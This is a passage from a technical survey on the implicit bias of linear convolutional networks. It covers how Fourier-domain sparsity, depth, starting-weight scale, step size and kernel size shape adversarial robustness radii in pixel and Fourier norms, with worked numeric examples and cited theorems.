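For the wave, the largest possible weight is 1.41/10 = 0.141, so at least 50 pixels must have nonzero weights for the weight vector to have length 1. A classifier that uses few frequencies must therefore spread its weights over many pixels, and an attacker with a pixel-ℓ∞ budget can change all of those pixels at once.

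This is one form of the finite uncertainty principle, a family of results which say that a vector and its Fourier transform cannot both be concentrated in a few places. The best-known form, which Donoho and Stark published in 1989, counts nonzero entries: the number of nonzero pixels times the number of nonzero frequencies is at least D. Wigderson and Wigderson (2020), in *The uncertainty principle*, derived both forms from the same two facts, that the transform's entries all have the same small size and that it preserves length up to scaling. They also note that counting is fragile, because a tiny nonzero entry counts as much as a large one. For robustness the version with norms is the useful one, since it translates directly into radii. For every linear classifier and every separable training set,

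(pixel-ℓ∞ radius) × (Fourier-ℓ∞ radius) ≤ (ℓ2 radius)² / √D.

For the averaging predictor in the running example, both sides equal 4.5 (1.5 × 3 on the left and 9/2 on the right). If a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images had equal Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii, its pixel-ℓ∞ radius would be about 55 times smaller.

A predictor can be sparse in the Fourier domain without having weights on every pixel. The comb, for example, uses ten frequencies and ten pixels, and its radius is moderate in both norms. *Uncertainty in time–frequency representations on finite Abelian groups and applications* records that whenever a number k divides D, some vector has exactly k nonzero pixels and D/k nonzero frequencies. But the product of the two counts equals D only for evenly spaced combs, possibly shifted or multiplied by a wave, and *Uncertainty principles as forcing mechanisms* (2026) proves that a vector whose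 product is only slightly above D must be close to one of these. A predictor that uses a few unrelated frequencies will normally have weights on nearly all pixels.

### Guaranteed strengths and typical weaknesses

The optimality theorem covers one norm, but it implies minimum radii in the others. Write R for the convolutional network's Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, the largest any linear classifier can have on the training set. The largest Fourier coefficient of a perturbation is at most its ℓ2 norm, at most its Fourier-ℓ1 norm, at most 1/√D times its pixel-ℓ1 norm and at most √D times its pixel-ℓ∞ norm. The network's radius is therefore

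- at least R in ℓ2 and in Fourier-ℓ1;
- at least √D · R in pixel-ℓ1;
- at least R/√D in pixel-ℓ∞.

With R = 3 and D = 4, these minimums are 3, 3, 6 and 1.5, matching the table for the running example. The averaging predictor attains only the guaranteed minimum in every norm, because it has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient.

The pixel-ℓ1 bound implies that a perturbation with a small pixel-ℓ1 norm has only small Fourier coefficients. Changing a few pixels is therefore an inefficient way to attack this network, unless the change to those pixels is very large. This conflicts with a remark by Faghri and colleagues. They correctly observe that a perturbation must have at least one Fourier coefficient above R to fool the network, but then say that perturbations with a small pixel-ℓ1 norm, which change only a few pixels, satisfy this condition.

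There is also a limit to how much ℓ2 robustness the convolutional network can give up relative to the fully connected one. Let β_c be the convolutional solution and β_f the fully connected one, both scaled to margin 1. Then

‖β_c‖₂ ≤ ‖β̂_c‖₁ ≤ ‖β̂_f‖₁ ≤ √D · ‖β_f‖₂.

The middle step holds because β_c has the smallest ‖β̂‖₁ of all predictors with that margin. The outer two steps are the standard inequalities between ℓ1 and ℓ2. The convolutional network's ℓ2 radius is therefore at least 1/√D of the fully connected network's. It is only 13% smaller in the running example, but it can be smaller by a factor close to √D. Suppose a training image has 100 pixels, one with a value of 10.01 and the rest with a value of 0.01. Its Fourier coefficients are all 1, except the constant coefficient, which is 1.1. The convolutional network puts all its weight on that slightly larger coefficient, so it averages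 all 100 pixels, 99 of which are nearly blank. Its ℓ2 radius is 1.1, against 10.01 for the fully connected network. The gap is larger in pixel-ℓ∞, where the radii are 0.11 and 9.1.

The convolutional network can be more robust than the fully connected one to pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations, as it is when both are trained on the single input (6, 1, −4, 1). The largest Fourier coefficients of this input, both equal to 5, belong to the one-cycle wave, which on four pixels is proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0). The convolutional network ends at (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), with a pixel-ℓ∞ radius of 5. The fully connected network ends at a multiple of the input, with a radius of 4.5. This happens because the wave is zero on half of the pixels. It is a comb multiplied by a wave, one of the special vectors that are concentrated in both the pixel and Fourier descriptions.

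A more typical case is a single training input of 100 independent standard normal numbers. Its largest Fourier coefficient has a magnitude of about 2.1, and the other radii follow from that and from averages of the normal distribution:

| Norm of the perturbation | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| pixel-ℓ1 | 21 | 36 |
| ℓ2 | 3.0 | 10 |
| pixel-ℓ∞ | 0.33 | 1.25 |
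| Fourier-ℓ1 | 4.2 | 48 |

The convolutional network has a general advantage only in the norm that the theorem covers. Its pixel-ℓ1 advantage on the running example was specific to that input. Most of its deficit in pixel-ℓ∞ comes from its smaller ℓ2 radius. Spreading weights over pixels contributes little, because the fully connected network's noise-like weights also cover all pixels. With the same ℓ2 radius, the two predictors would differ in pixel-ℓ∞ by only about 13%. The uncertainty principle explains why a Fourier-sparse predictor does badly in pixel-ℓ∞, but a predictor without that sparsity can do nearly as badly. The bias reduces robustness only slightly when a few frequencies carry most of the useful signal, and much more when the signal is spread evenly over the spectrum.

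### Points outside the training set

The formula for the radius also gives a new input's distance from the boundary, y⟨β, x⟩/‖β‖∗, but training maximizes the smallest such distance only over the training points. Suppose the first pixel alone determines the true label in the running example, so the new input (3, −2, −1, −1) has label +1. The averaging predictor is the most robust possible on the training point, but it gives −1/6 on this new input and misclassifies it without any perturbation. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints guarantee correct labels only near the training set.

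Which norm should be small depends on the data as well as the attack. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for linear classifiers that fit perturbed training points, limiting their error on perturbed new ones. Earlier work had recommended a small ‖β‖₁, the dual norm, against pixel-ℓ∞ attacks. The bounds support this when the true predictor has few nonzero weights, but for the same attack they favour a small ‖β‖₂ when the true predictor is dense and the inputs are sparse. The same reasoning in Fourier coordinates suggests that a small ‖β̂‖₁ helps on new inputs if the true rule uses few frequencies, though this is only an analogy because the paper did not analyse convolutional networks.

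Fitting the training data completely can make a classifier less robust. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied Gaussian inputs labelled by a linear rule without noise. They used adversarial training against pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations and compared the maximum-ℓ2-margin solution that this training approaches with a classifier kept from reaching that limit by an ℓ2 penalty. The penalized classifier was more accurate on new points under attack. In simulations with 1,000 training points and 8,000 dimensions, early stopping also helped, and both the penalty and early stopping improved accuracy on unperturbed points.

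The clearest explanation of the effect is for linear regression. The learned weights can err along the direction of the true weights or at right angles to it. An attacker who is not allowed to change the true answer can exploit only the error at right angles, and a moderate penalty reduces that error faster than it increases the error along the true direction.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that when the target function is smooth, every regression method that fits noisy training values exactly falls short of the best achievable error under attack. Such a method must reproduce the noise at each training point, and the attacker can shift a new input onto a training point with an especially large error. More data can make this worse, because more training points come within the attacker's reach. The result does not distinguish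 between architectures, but it means that robustness within a large radius of the training points is weak evidence of robustness elsewhere.

### A test on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested the Fourier-ℓ∞ prediction on the same kind of noiseless Gaussian data. Each input had 100 independent standard normal coordinates, and a random linear rule labeled the inputs. They varied the ratio of dimensions to training points from 1 (100 points) to 32 (about 3 points) and ran every setting with three random seeds. Training ran for 10,000 steps, with the learning rate tuned for each method. To measure a classifier's radius, they attacked the training points with perturbations of increasing size and recorded the largest size that caused no errors. Since the minimum-norm problem is convex, a standard solver could compute the best possible radius for comparison.

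A linear classifier with an explicit penalty on ‖β̂‖₁ came close to the solver's optimum. The two-layer convolutional network, trained by plain gradient descent, approached it more slowly and had not quite reached it when training stopped. In a companion experiment on linear classifiers without convolutions, the best optimizer and the best penalty were different for each pixel norm, as the duality predicts. The differences between methods grew with the ratio of dimensions to training points. Adversarial training matched the best pixel-ℓ∞ radius only when the researchers set the perturbation size to that radius.

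These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the test is narrow. Unlike photographs, Gaussian inputs are not concentrated at particular frequencies, and the researchers measured the convolutional network's robustness only in the norm where it should do best. They did not measure how much robustness it lost in pixel norms.

The corollary guarantees the exact optimum in the limit, so the remaining gap also needs an explanation. Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, ruled out rounding errors and a wrongly scaled Fourier transform, and attributed the gap to limited training time, the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. Tuning the starting weights closed the gap in 2 dimensions but not in 100.

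## Depth, starting weights and training time

The two-layer convolutional network reaches the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ radius only in the limit of infinite training. With more convolution layers, even infinite training does not guarantee it. After finite training, the classifier can still be close to the fully connected solution, and how close depends mostly on the size of the starting weights.

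### More layers, a sparser penalty and several stopping places

In a network with L layers (L − 1 full-width convolutions and an output layer), each Fourier coefficient of the predictor is a product of L numbers, β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k] · … · ŵ_L[k]. The sum of their squared magnitudes is smallest when all L magnitudes are equal, and it is then L · |β̂[k]|^(2/L). Gunasekar and colleagues proved, under the same assumptions as for two layers, that the direction of β tends to that of a stationary point of

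minimize Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(2/L) subject to y⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point.

For L = 2, this is the ℓ1 problem. In a fully connected network, the corresponding minimum is L · ‖β‖₂^(2/L), which ranks predictors in the same order at every depth, so adding layers does not change which predictor has the lowest value.

In the convolutional network, extra layers increase the penalty for spreading a predictor across frequencies. With two layers, a predictor with a single Fourier coefficient of 1 and one with four coefficients of 1/4 both have a penalty of 1. The second predictor's penalty rises to 1.59 with three layers and 3.03 with ten, while the first stays at 1. As the number of layers L grows, the penalty approaches the number of frequencies with nonzero coefficients.

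The drawback is that for L > 2 the problem is no longer convex, and the stationarity condition constrains only the frequencies that β already uses. On the running example, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), a three-layer penalty has three local minima, one for each real wave:

| β | Wave | Σ\|β̂[k]\|^(2/3) | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | constant | 0.48 | 3 |
| (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2) | alternation | 1 | 1 |
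| (1/2, 0, −1/2, 0) | one cycle | 1.26 | 1 |

The alternating predictor has all its weight at the highest frequency, where x is a third as strong as at frequency 0, but it is still a local minimum. Moving a little weight to frequency 0, so that β̂[0] = 0.001 and β̂[2] = 0.997, keeps the margin at 1 but raises the penalty from 1 to about 1.008. The penalty falls below 1 only once β̂[0] exceeds about 0.10.

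To see why the third layer matters, suppose every layer gets a small weight a at the unused frequency 0. With two layers, this adds 2a² to the sum of squares and 3a² to ⟨β, x⟩. The weights at frequency 2 can then shrink enough to remove 6a² from the sum, so the change lowers the total however small a is. With three layers, it adds 3a² to the sum of squares but only 3a³ to ⟨β, x⟩. For small a, the increase is larger than the reduction it allows at frequency 2.

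### How the starting weights choose among them

Gradient descent can really end at the alternating predictor. Let all three layers start at (0.35, −0.15, 0.15, −0.15), whose Fourier coefficients are (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). With the exponential loss and very small steps, the layers stay equal, and the weight a at frequency k grows at a rate proportional to x̂[k] · a². Its reciprocal therefore falls along a straight line,

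1/aₖ = 1/aₖ(0) − x̂[k] · s,

where s measures the training signal accumulated so far. The first reciprocal to reach zero belongs to the frequency with the largest x̂[k] · aₖ(0). Here that is frequency 2, with 1 × 0.4 against 3 × 0.1 for frequency 0. At s = 2.5 its weights become infinite, while those at frequency 0 have only grown to 0.4 and never get any larger. The network ends with a radius of 1.

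A two-layer network that starts from the same weights behaves differently because its weights grow exponentially, as aₖ(0) · e^(x̂[k]·s). A larger starting weight is then only a constant factor, which a faster growth rate always overcomes. Frequency 0 overtakes frequency 2 when the loss is still about 0.07, and the network converges to the averaging predictor, which has a radius of 3.

For L > 2 layers that all start with the same weights, the winning frequency is the one with the largest x̂[k] · aₖ(0)^(L−2). For alternation to win, its starting weights must be 3 times as large as those at frequency 0 with three layers, 1.7 times with four and 1.15 times with ten. Giving every frequency the same starting weight helps, at least in this example, but shrinking all starting weights by a common factor does not, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

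### Why the robustness guarantee stops at two layers

The guarantee can fail at the global minimum as well as at a poor local minimum. Take two training points with label +1, (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −0.5, 2.5, −0.5). Their Fourier coefficients are (3, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 3, 0). The predictor (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) uses frequencies 0 and 2 equally, has ‖β̂‖₁ = 0.4 and reaches the best possible Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 2.5. The averaging predictor (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) uses one frequency and has a radius of only 2, but its three-layer penalty is lower, at 0.63 against 0.68.

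The radius depends on ‖β̂‖₁ at every depth, because a perturbation affects the output only through β, however many layers produce it. Training a two-layer network minimizes this same norm. For L > 2, training minimizes a different quantity, which violates the triangle inequality and so is neither a norm nor the dual of any norm on perturbations. Deeper linear networks therefore lose the guarantee that training minimizes ‖β̂‖₁, but they are not always less robust than shallow ones. On the running example, a three-layer network that starts with equal weight at all frequencies still ends at the averaging predictor.

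### What follows without assuming convergence

Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that the loss goes to zero and that both weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. Later work proved part of this, mostly for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2020) and *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) cover homogeneous networks in general, including many nonlinear ones. According to Yun and colleagues' summary of the results, once training has classified every point correctly, the weights grow without limit, converge in direction and align with the negative gradient. The limiting direction is a stationary point of the smallest-weights problem. For fully connected linear networks, Ji and Telgarsky also proved convergence to the Euclidean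 maximum-margin classifier without assuming that the gradient converges in direction. The general result is weaker for convolutional networks because it describes the weights rather than the predictor.

Yun and colleagues closed some of this distance with a formulation that covers fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks at once. They write the network's output as

f(x) = Σ M(x)[j₁, …, j_L] · v₁[j₁] · … · v_L[j_L],

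where v₁, …, v_L hold the weights of the layers and the sum runs over all combinations of indices. The array M(x), which they call the data tensor, depends only on the input and the architecture. For two layers it is a matrix. On the running example, the convolutional network's matrix has the rows (3, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, 3), (1, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 1), all divided by 2. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients of x. The direction with the largest factor is the constant vector, and both layers converge to it.

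Yun and colleagues call a network orthogonally decomposable if the perpendicular directions are the same for every input x and only the stretching factors vary, as linear functions of x. The fixed directions are waves in a full-width convolutional network and single coordinates in a diagonal network. A change of coordinates turns any orthogonally decomposable network into a diagonal one, and the 2/L penalty applies in the new coordinates.

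For this class they proved that the loss goes to zero if, at every frequency, the squared magnitude of each earlier layer's starting weight exceeds that of the last layer's by at least some fixed positive amount, however small. Anyone can check this condition before training, unlike an assumption about how training will end. It holds with probability 1 if the output weights start at zero and the others are drawn at random. Yun and colleagues do not need to assume that the weights converge in direction, but they do assume that the gradient with respect to β does. In the conference version of their paper, they claimed to have removed this assumption too, but they later withdrew the claim because of an error in the proof. No convergence assumption is needed for two layers and a single training point, a case that includes the running example but little else.

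### Large starting weights under squared loss

All of these theorems describe classification after infinite training. In regression with squared loss, the starting weights permanently affect the learned function, because the weights stop growing once the network fits its targets.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this dependence for a two-layer diagonal network. Each coefficient of the predictor is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so β starts at zero. If gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the solution that minimizes

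Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) behaves like z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log |z|, only slightly faster than |z|. If the starting scale α is large, all coefficients fall in the small-z range, so training minimizes the Euclidean norm. If α is tiny, nearly all nonzero coefficients fall in the large-z range, so training approximately minimizes the ℓ1 norm.

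A similar calculation works for the two-layer convolutional network on the running example, now with a target output of 1. Let the filter start at (2α, 0, 0, 0), which gives it the weight α at every frequency, and let the output weights start at zero. Gradient flow then gives

β̂[k] = (α²/2) · sinh(2 · x̂[k] · s),

and training stops when ⟨β, x⟩ = 1. If α is large, this happens while s is small. The hyperbolic sine is nearly a straight line there, so β̂ is proportional to x̂, as in the fully connected network. If α is small, s must grow until the exponential part of the curve takes over, and frequency 0 pulls ahead.

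| Starting weight α | β̂[0] / β̂[1] | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 26.5 | 2.80 |
| 0.01 | 563 | 2.99 |

The same architecture therefore covers the whole range from the fully connected radius of 2 to the convolutional optimum of 3.

The minimum ℓ1 norm is harder to approach than the minimum Euclidean norm. Woodworth and colleagues gave sufficient conditions on the starting value α for coming within a chosen percentage of either minimum. For 100 coefficients, a tolerance of 10% and minimum norms of 1, an α of about 7 is large enough for the (squared) Euclidean norm, while their condition for the ℓ1 norm requires an α below 10⁻⁴³⁴. Smaller problems can need far less extreme values, as the table shows, but the α required for the ℓ1 norm shrinks exponentially with the number of coefficients. They suggest this as a reason why it has been hard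 to show the sparse limit clearly in experiments.

If only r of the d coefficients of the true predictor are nonzero, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r · log d training points to generalize well, while the Euclidean solution needs on the order of d. Small starting weights therefore improve generalization when the true predictor uses few frequencies.

Squared loss also changes the effect of depth. For diagonal networks with more than two layers, Yun and colleagues found that small starting weights lead to a weighted ℓ1 norm, Σ |βₖ| / aₖ^(L−2), rather than the 2/L penalty. Here aₖ is the relative size of the starting weight for coefficient k. The result extends to full-width convolutional networks if the inputs are symmetric, like (3, 1, 1, 1), so that their Fourier coefficients are real. For a single training point, minimizing this norm selects the frequency with the largest x̂[k] ·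 aₖ^(L−2), the same rule as in the classification example above. With several points, the two losses can lead to different solutions. The 2/L penalty comes from minimizing the squared weights, which gradient descent does not always do on regression problems, as Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021) also note in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*.

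### How small the loss must become in classification

With the exponential loss, training never stops, and any finite starting scale eventually gives way to the sparse solution. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, asked how long "eventually" is. They studied diagonal networks with L layers that start at scale α and train until the loss reaches some value ε. For large α, the network stays near the Euclidean solution until

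ε = exp(−c · α^L),

where c stands for a factor that does not grow with α. Before that point the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, a situation known as the kernel regime.

On the running example the convolutional network shows this directly. The formula for β̂[k] is the same as in regression, but s now keeps growing, so a network with large starting weights passes through all the radii between 2 and 3 in turn. How far it has come depends only on the ratio of −log(loss) to α². It reaches a radius of 2.8 when −log(loss) = 100α²:

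| Starting weight α | Loss at which the radius reaches 2.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |

The last number is far too small for standard floating-point arithmetic. Ordinary gradient descent at a fixed step size can't reach even the middle one in practice, since the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. With α = 1, a convolutional network trained to a loss of 10⁻⁶ still has a radius of about 2.4.

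Moroshko and colleagues also found that, if the set of training points nearest the boundary stays the same, a network with large starting weights first approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier, then moves through the minimizers of the intermediate penalties that Woodworth and colleagues had found for regression, and arrives at the ℓ1 solution. When that set changed during training, their simulations deviated from this path. Some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and even in tiny problems with moderate settings the classifier resembled neither the Euclidean nor the ℓ1 solution. Making a network k times as wide has the effect of multiplying its starting weights by √k.

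Under squared loss, sufficiently large starting weights keep the network near its linear approximation throughout training, however long it runs. Under exponential loss, they do so for any fixed training time but not for all time, so theorems about large initialization and theorems about infinite training can reach opposite conclusions for the same network.

The robustness prediction is therefore incomplete without the optimizer's settings. After ordinary training, the claim that a linear convolutional network is optimally robust in Fourier-ℓ∞ is close to true if the starting weights are small, but can be quite wrong if they are not. This fits Faghri and colleagues' test on Gaussian data, in which the convolutional network was still short of the optimum after 10,000 steps.

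### Step size and random batches

Gradient flow simplifies proofs, but actual training takes finite steps and usually computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent). *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* analyses both finite steps and random batches for diagonal networks of any depth under squared loss. Its main result is that gradient descent ends exactly where gradient flow would have ended from slightly different starting weights. The bound on this difference in starting weights is proportional to the largest step size. An earlier analysis of deep diagonal networks required exponentially small steps.

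The two-layer case shows where the shift comes from. If both layers hold the same positive weights, a step of size η multiplies each coefficient of β by (1 − 2ηg)², where g is the gradient for that coefficient. On a logarithmic scale, this adds

2 · log(1 − 2ηg) ≈ −4ηg − 4η²g².

Gradient flow has only the first term. The second term is always negative, whichever way the coefficient moves, and its sum over training acts like a reduction of the starting value. This reduction is largest for coefficients with large gradients, which are typically the ones that end up nonzero. Finite steps therefore do not directly promote sparsity, and in deeper networks they slightly discourage it, because a smaller starting value gives a coefficient more weight in the ℓ1 norm.

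The effect is small. In experiments with 20 measurements and 100 coefficients, 3 of them nonzero in the true predictor, the shift grew linearly with the step size, as predicted. The starting scale affected the bound on the distance from the minimum ℓ1 norm much more than the step size did. Random batches of 5 examples made the path visibly noisy, but the shift still grew linearly. The proof for random batches covers only networks whose coefficients all stay positive.

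The paper does not treat convolution, but some of its results also apply to convolutional networks. The step-by-step match between full-width convolutional and diagonal networks also holds for finite steps and random batches. If all inputs are symmetric and all layers start at the same symmetric filter with positive Fourier coefficients, the coefficients stay real, and the theorem for positive networks applies unchanged, provided that some predictor with nonnegative Fourier coefficients fits the data. The running example meets these conditions, but photographs do not, because their Fourier coefficients are complex and the network must also learn the phases. The proofs do not cover learning the phases or the exponential loss. Step size probably does not matter much more in those cases, but nobody has proved this.

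### Dominant frequencies first

Small starting weights also make the network learn some frequencies before others. Under squared loss, while the network's output is close to zero, the gradient is determined by z, the average of the training inputs after each is multiplied by its label. If both layers of the convolutional network start with weight α at frequency k and their phases match the data, those weights grow like α · e^(|ẑ[k]|·t) and become sizeable after a time of about log(1/α)/|ẑ[k]|. With α = 0.001, a frequency with |ẑ[k]| = 3 takes about 2.3 units of time and one with |ẑ[k]| = 1 takes about 6.9. If the stronger frequency is enough to fit the labels, the network fits them while its weights at the weaker frequency are still small.

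In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset…*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) studied this competition. They found that linear convolutional networks learn a dataset's structure in ordered, fairly abrupt stages, and that at each stage the network relies on the dominant frequencies of the part it is learning. The dominant frequencies are the strongest ones in the data, which in photographs are often low. They call this reliance a dominant frequency bias and suggest that it helps explain why practical convolutional networks take shortcuts and rely more on texture than on shape.

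## Kernel size, number of channels and padding

The theorems so far assume full-width filters, one filter per layer and circular convolution. Practical networks use short filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, apply many in each layer, with each producing one "channel", and pad the image with zeros. Jagadeesan and colleagues worked out how short filters and multiple channels change the bias of two-layer linear networks.

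The induced regularizer R_K(β) is the smallest value of ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² for which û[k] · v̂[k] = β̂[k] at every frequency k, where the network's filter u has K entries and its output weights v have D. Even a network with a one-pixel filter can express every predictor β, so the kernel size K affects only the value of R_K(β).

### From the Euclidean norm to Fourier sparsity

When the kernel has full width (K = D), the penalty is 2‖β̂‖₁. When K = 1, the filter is a single number u that multiplies every pixel, so β = u · v/√D. The sum of squares is u² + D‖β‖₂²/u², whose minimum over u is 2√D · ‖β‖₂. The factor √D comes from the scaling of the convolution and does not affect which predictor minimizes the penalty, so a one-pixel convolution has the same bias as a fully connected network.

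Between these extremes the frequencies are no longer independent, because K numbers determine all D coefficients of the filter. For K = 2 and a filter (c₀, c₁), the squared magnitude |û[k]|² is proportional to 1 + α · cos(2πk/D), where α = 2c₀c₁/(c₀² + c₁²) lies between −1 and 1. Choosing the best α gives

R₂(β) = 2√D · √( min over α of Σₖ |β̂[k]|² / (1 + α · cos(2πk/D)) ).

At α = ±1 a term can have a zero denominator, so strictly the minimum is a limit. A filter that averages neighbours has α near 1 and reduces the weight norm needed to represent low frequencies, while one that subtracts neighbours has α near −1 and does the same for high frequencies. Neither helps with a wave that has four pixels per cycle, because its cosine is zero. Jagadeesan and colleagues saw a hint of band-pass structure in this formula, since nearby frequencies always need similar weight norms. They doubted that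 a simple closed form exists even for K = 2.

For larger K they proved two pairs of bounds:

- 2√(D/K) · ‖β‖₂ ≤ R_K(β) ≤ 2√D · ‖β‖₂
- 2‖β̂‖₁ ≤ R_K(β) ≤ 2√⌈D/K⌉ · ‖β̂‖₁

where ⌈D/K⌉ is D/K rounded up. The lower bound in the first line has a short proof. No Fourier coefficient of a K-entry filter exceeds √(K/D) · ‖u‖₂, so ‖β‖₂ is at most √(K/D) · ‖u‖₂ · ‖v‖₂, and the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means does the rest.

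A 3 × 3 filter has K = 9, so its penalty stays within a factor of √K = 3 of a multiple of the Euclidean norm, whatever the image size. For a full-width filter the factor is √D, which is 28 for a 28 × 28 image. A small kernel also limits the loss of ℓ2 robustness. If β_K minimizes R_K among predictors with margin 1, and β_f is the fully connected solution, the same bounds on the penalty give ‖β_K‖₂ ≤ √K · ‖β_f‖₂. With 3 × 3 filters, the ℓ2 radius is therefore at least a third of the largest possible one.

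The guarantee for the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius weakens as the filter shrinks. The radius is at least 1/√⌈D/K⌉ times the optimum (by the second line), or about 17% of the optimum for a filter of K = 3 pixels on an input of D = 100 pixels.

The following penalties are for predictors of Euclidean length 1 on D = 100 pixels, including the spike, comb and wave from the earlier comparison of radii.

| Predictor | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
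|---|---|---|---|---|
| spike (one pixel) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| comb (every tenth pixel) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6.3 |
| wave, 25 cycles | 20 | 14.1 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| wave, 3 cycles | 20 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| wave, 47 cycles | 20 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

The penalty for the comb falls only once the filter is longer than the gap between the comb's teeth. The slow wave with 3 cycles and the fast one with 47 have the same penalty at every kernel size. Flipping the sign of every second entry in the filter, the output weights and β leaves their norms unchanged but exchanges low and high frequencies (for even D). The penalty therefore favors neither low nor high frequencies for any K.

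### Why one filter can do the work of many

With C channels, the network has C filters u₁, …, u_C, each with its own output weights v_c, and β̂ is the sum of the products û_c · v̂_c. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, for one-dimensional inputs with a single value per pixel, adding channels never lowers the minimum weight norm needed to represent a predictor, even though it gives the network more weights.

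They first made the problem convex. Stack each channel's filter and output weights into one vector of K + D numbers, multiply that vector by its own transpose to get a square matrix, and add up the matrices of all channels. In terms of the resulting matrix Z,

- the sum of squared weights is the trace of Z, the sum of its diagonal entries;
- each coefficient of β̂ is a fixed linear function of Z;
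- Z is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank at most C.

The rank condition is the only nonconvex part of the problem. Without it, the problem is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Removing the condition is equivalent to allowing the network any number of channels, so the minimum can't be higher than with one channel.

To show that the two are equal, they started from an optimal solution with several channels. The optimality conditions force v̂_c = λ · û_c* with the same vector λ for every channel, where the star again denotes the complex conjugate. The predictor is then β̂ = λ · Σ_c |û_c|². Two filters a and b can therefore be replaced by a single filter c at no extra cost if

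|ĉ[k]|² = |â[k]|² + |b̂[k]|² at every frequency.

At full width, taking the square root of |â|² + |b̂|² at each frequency gives c. For short filters, this usually produces a filter with more than K entries, so the proof uses polynomials instead. It treats the entries of each filter as coefficients, p_a(x) = a[0] + a[1]x + …, and considers p_a(x)p_a(1/x) + p_b(x)p_b(1/x), which equals |â|² + |b̂|² on the unit circle. If α is a nonzero root of this expression, so is 1/α. A root on the unit circle must be a root of both p_a and p_b, because the two squared magnitudes add up to zero there, so it occurs an even number of times. Taking one root from each pair gives a real polynomial whose K coefficients are the entries of c.

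For instance, the filters (1, 1) and (1, 0) combine into the single filter (1.618, 0.618). The squared entries add up to 3 and the products of neighbouring entries add up to 1, both for the pair and for the single filter.

This step is a case of the Fejér–Riesz theorem, which concerns polynomials in one variable. Jagadeesan and colleagues remark that all their results extend to images, but this one does not carry over exactly, because polynomials in two variables generally do not factor. Take a 4 × 4 image that wraps around, 2 × 2 filters, and a predictor with weight 1 on one pixel and 1/4 on each of its four neighbours. Two channels realize this predictor at a cost of 8, which equals the lower bound 2‖β̂‖₁. One filter adds horizontal neighbours and the other adds vertical ones. A single filter with top row a, b and bottom row c, d could match that cost only if ab + cd = 1, ac + bd = 1, ad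 = 0 and bc = 0, and no real numbers satisfy all four equations. In this example, though, the filter with rows (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0) has a cost less than 1% above that of the two-channel network.

The semidefinite program implies that R_K is a norm for every K (for images, this requires enough channels). R_K is therefore the dual of some norm on perturbations.

### The perturbation norm that matches a short filter

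The matching norm follows directly from the definitions. Fix ‖u‖₂ = ‖v‖₂ = 1 and ask how large ⟨β, δ⟩ can get for a perturbation δ. For a given filter, the best output weights point along the filtered perturbation, so the answer is the length of δ after filtering, maximized over filters. The square of that length is

(1/D) · Σ u[j] · u[k] · r[j − k], with r[m] = Σ_d δ[d] · δ[(d + m) mod D],

where the first sum runs over all pairs of filter entries. The numbers r[m] are the circular autocorrelations of δ, which measure how similar δ is to itself after a shift by m pixels. Put them in a K × K matrix with r[j − k] in row j and column k, and let λ_K(δ) be its largest eigenvalue. The matching norm is then

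‖δ‖₍K₎ = √(λ_K(δ)/D), and ⟨β, δ⟩ ≤ ½ · R_K(β) · ‖δ‖₍K₎.

Three kernel sizes allow a quick check:

- For K = 1 the matrix is the single number r[0] = ‖δ‖₂², so the norm is ‖δ‖₂/√D.
- For K = 2 the largest eigenvalue is ‖δ‖₂² + |r[1]|, which adds the strength of the correlation between neighbours, whatever its sign.
- For K = D the eigenvalues are D · |δ̂[k]|², so the norm is the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm.

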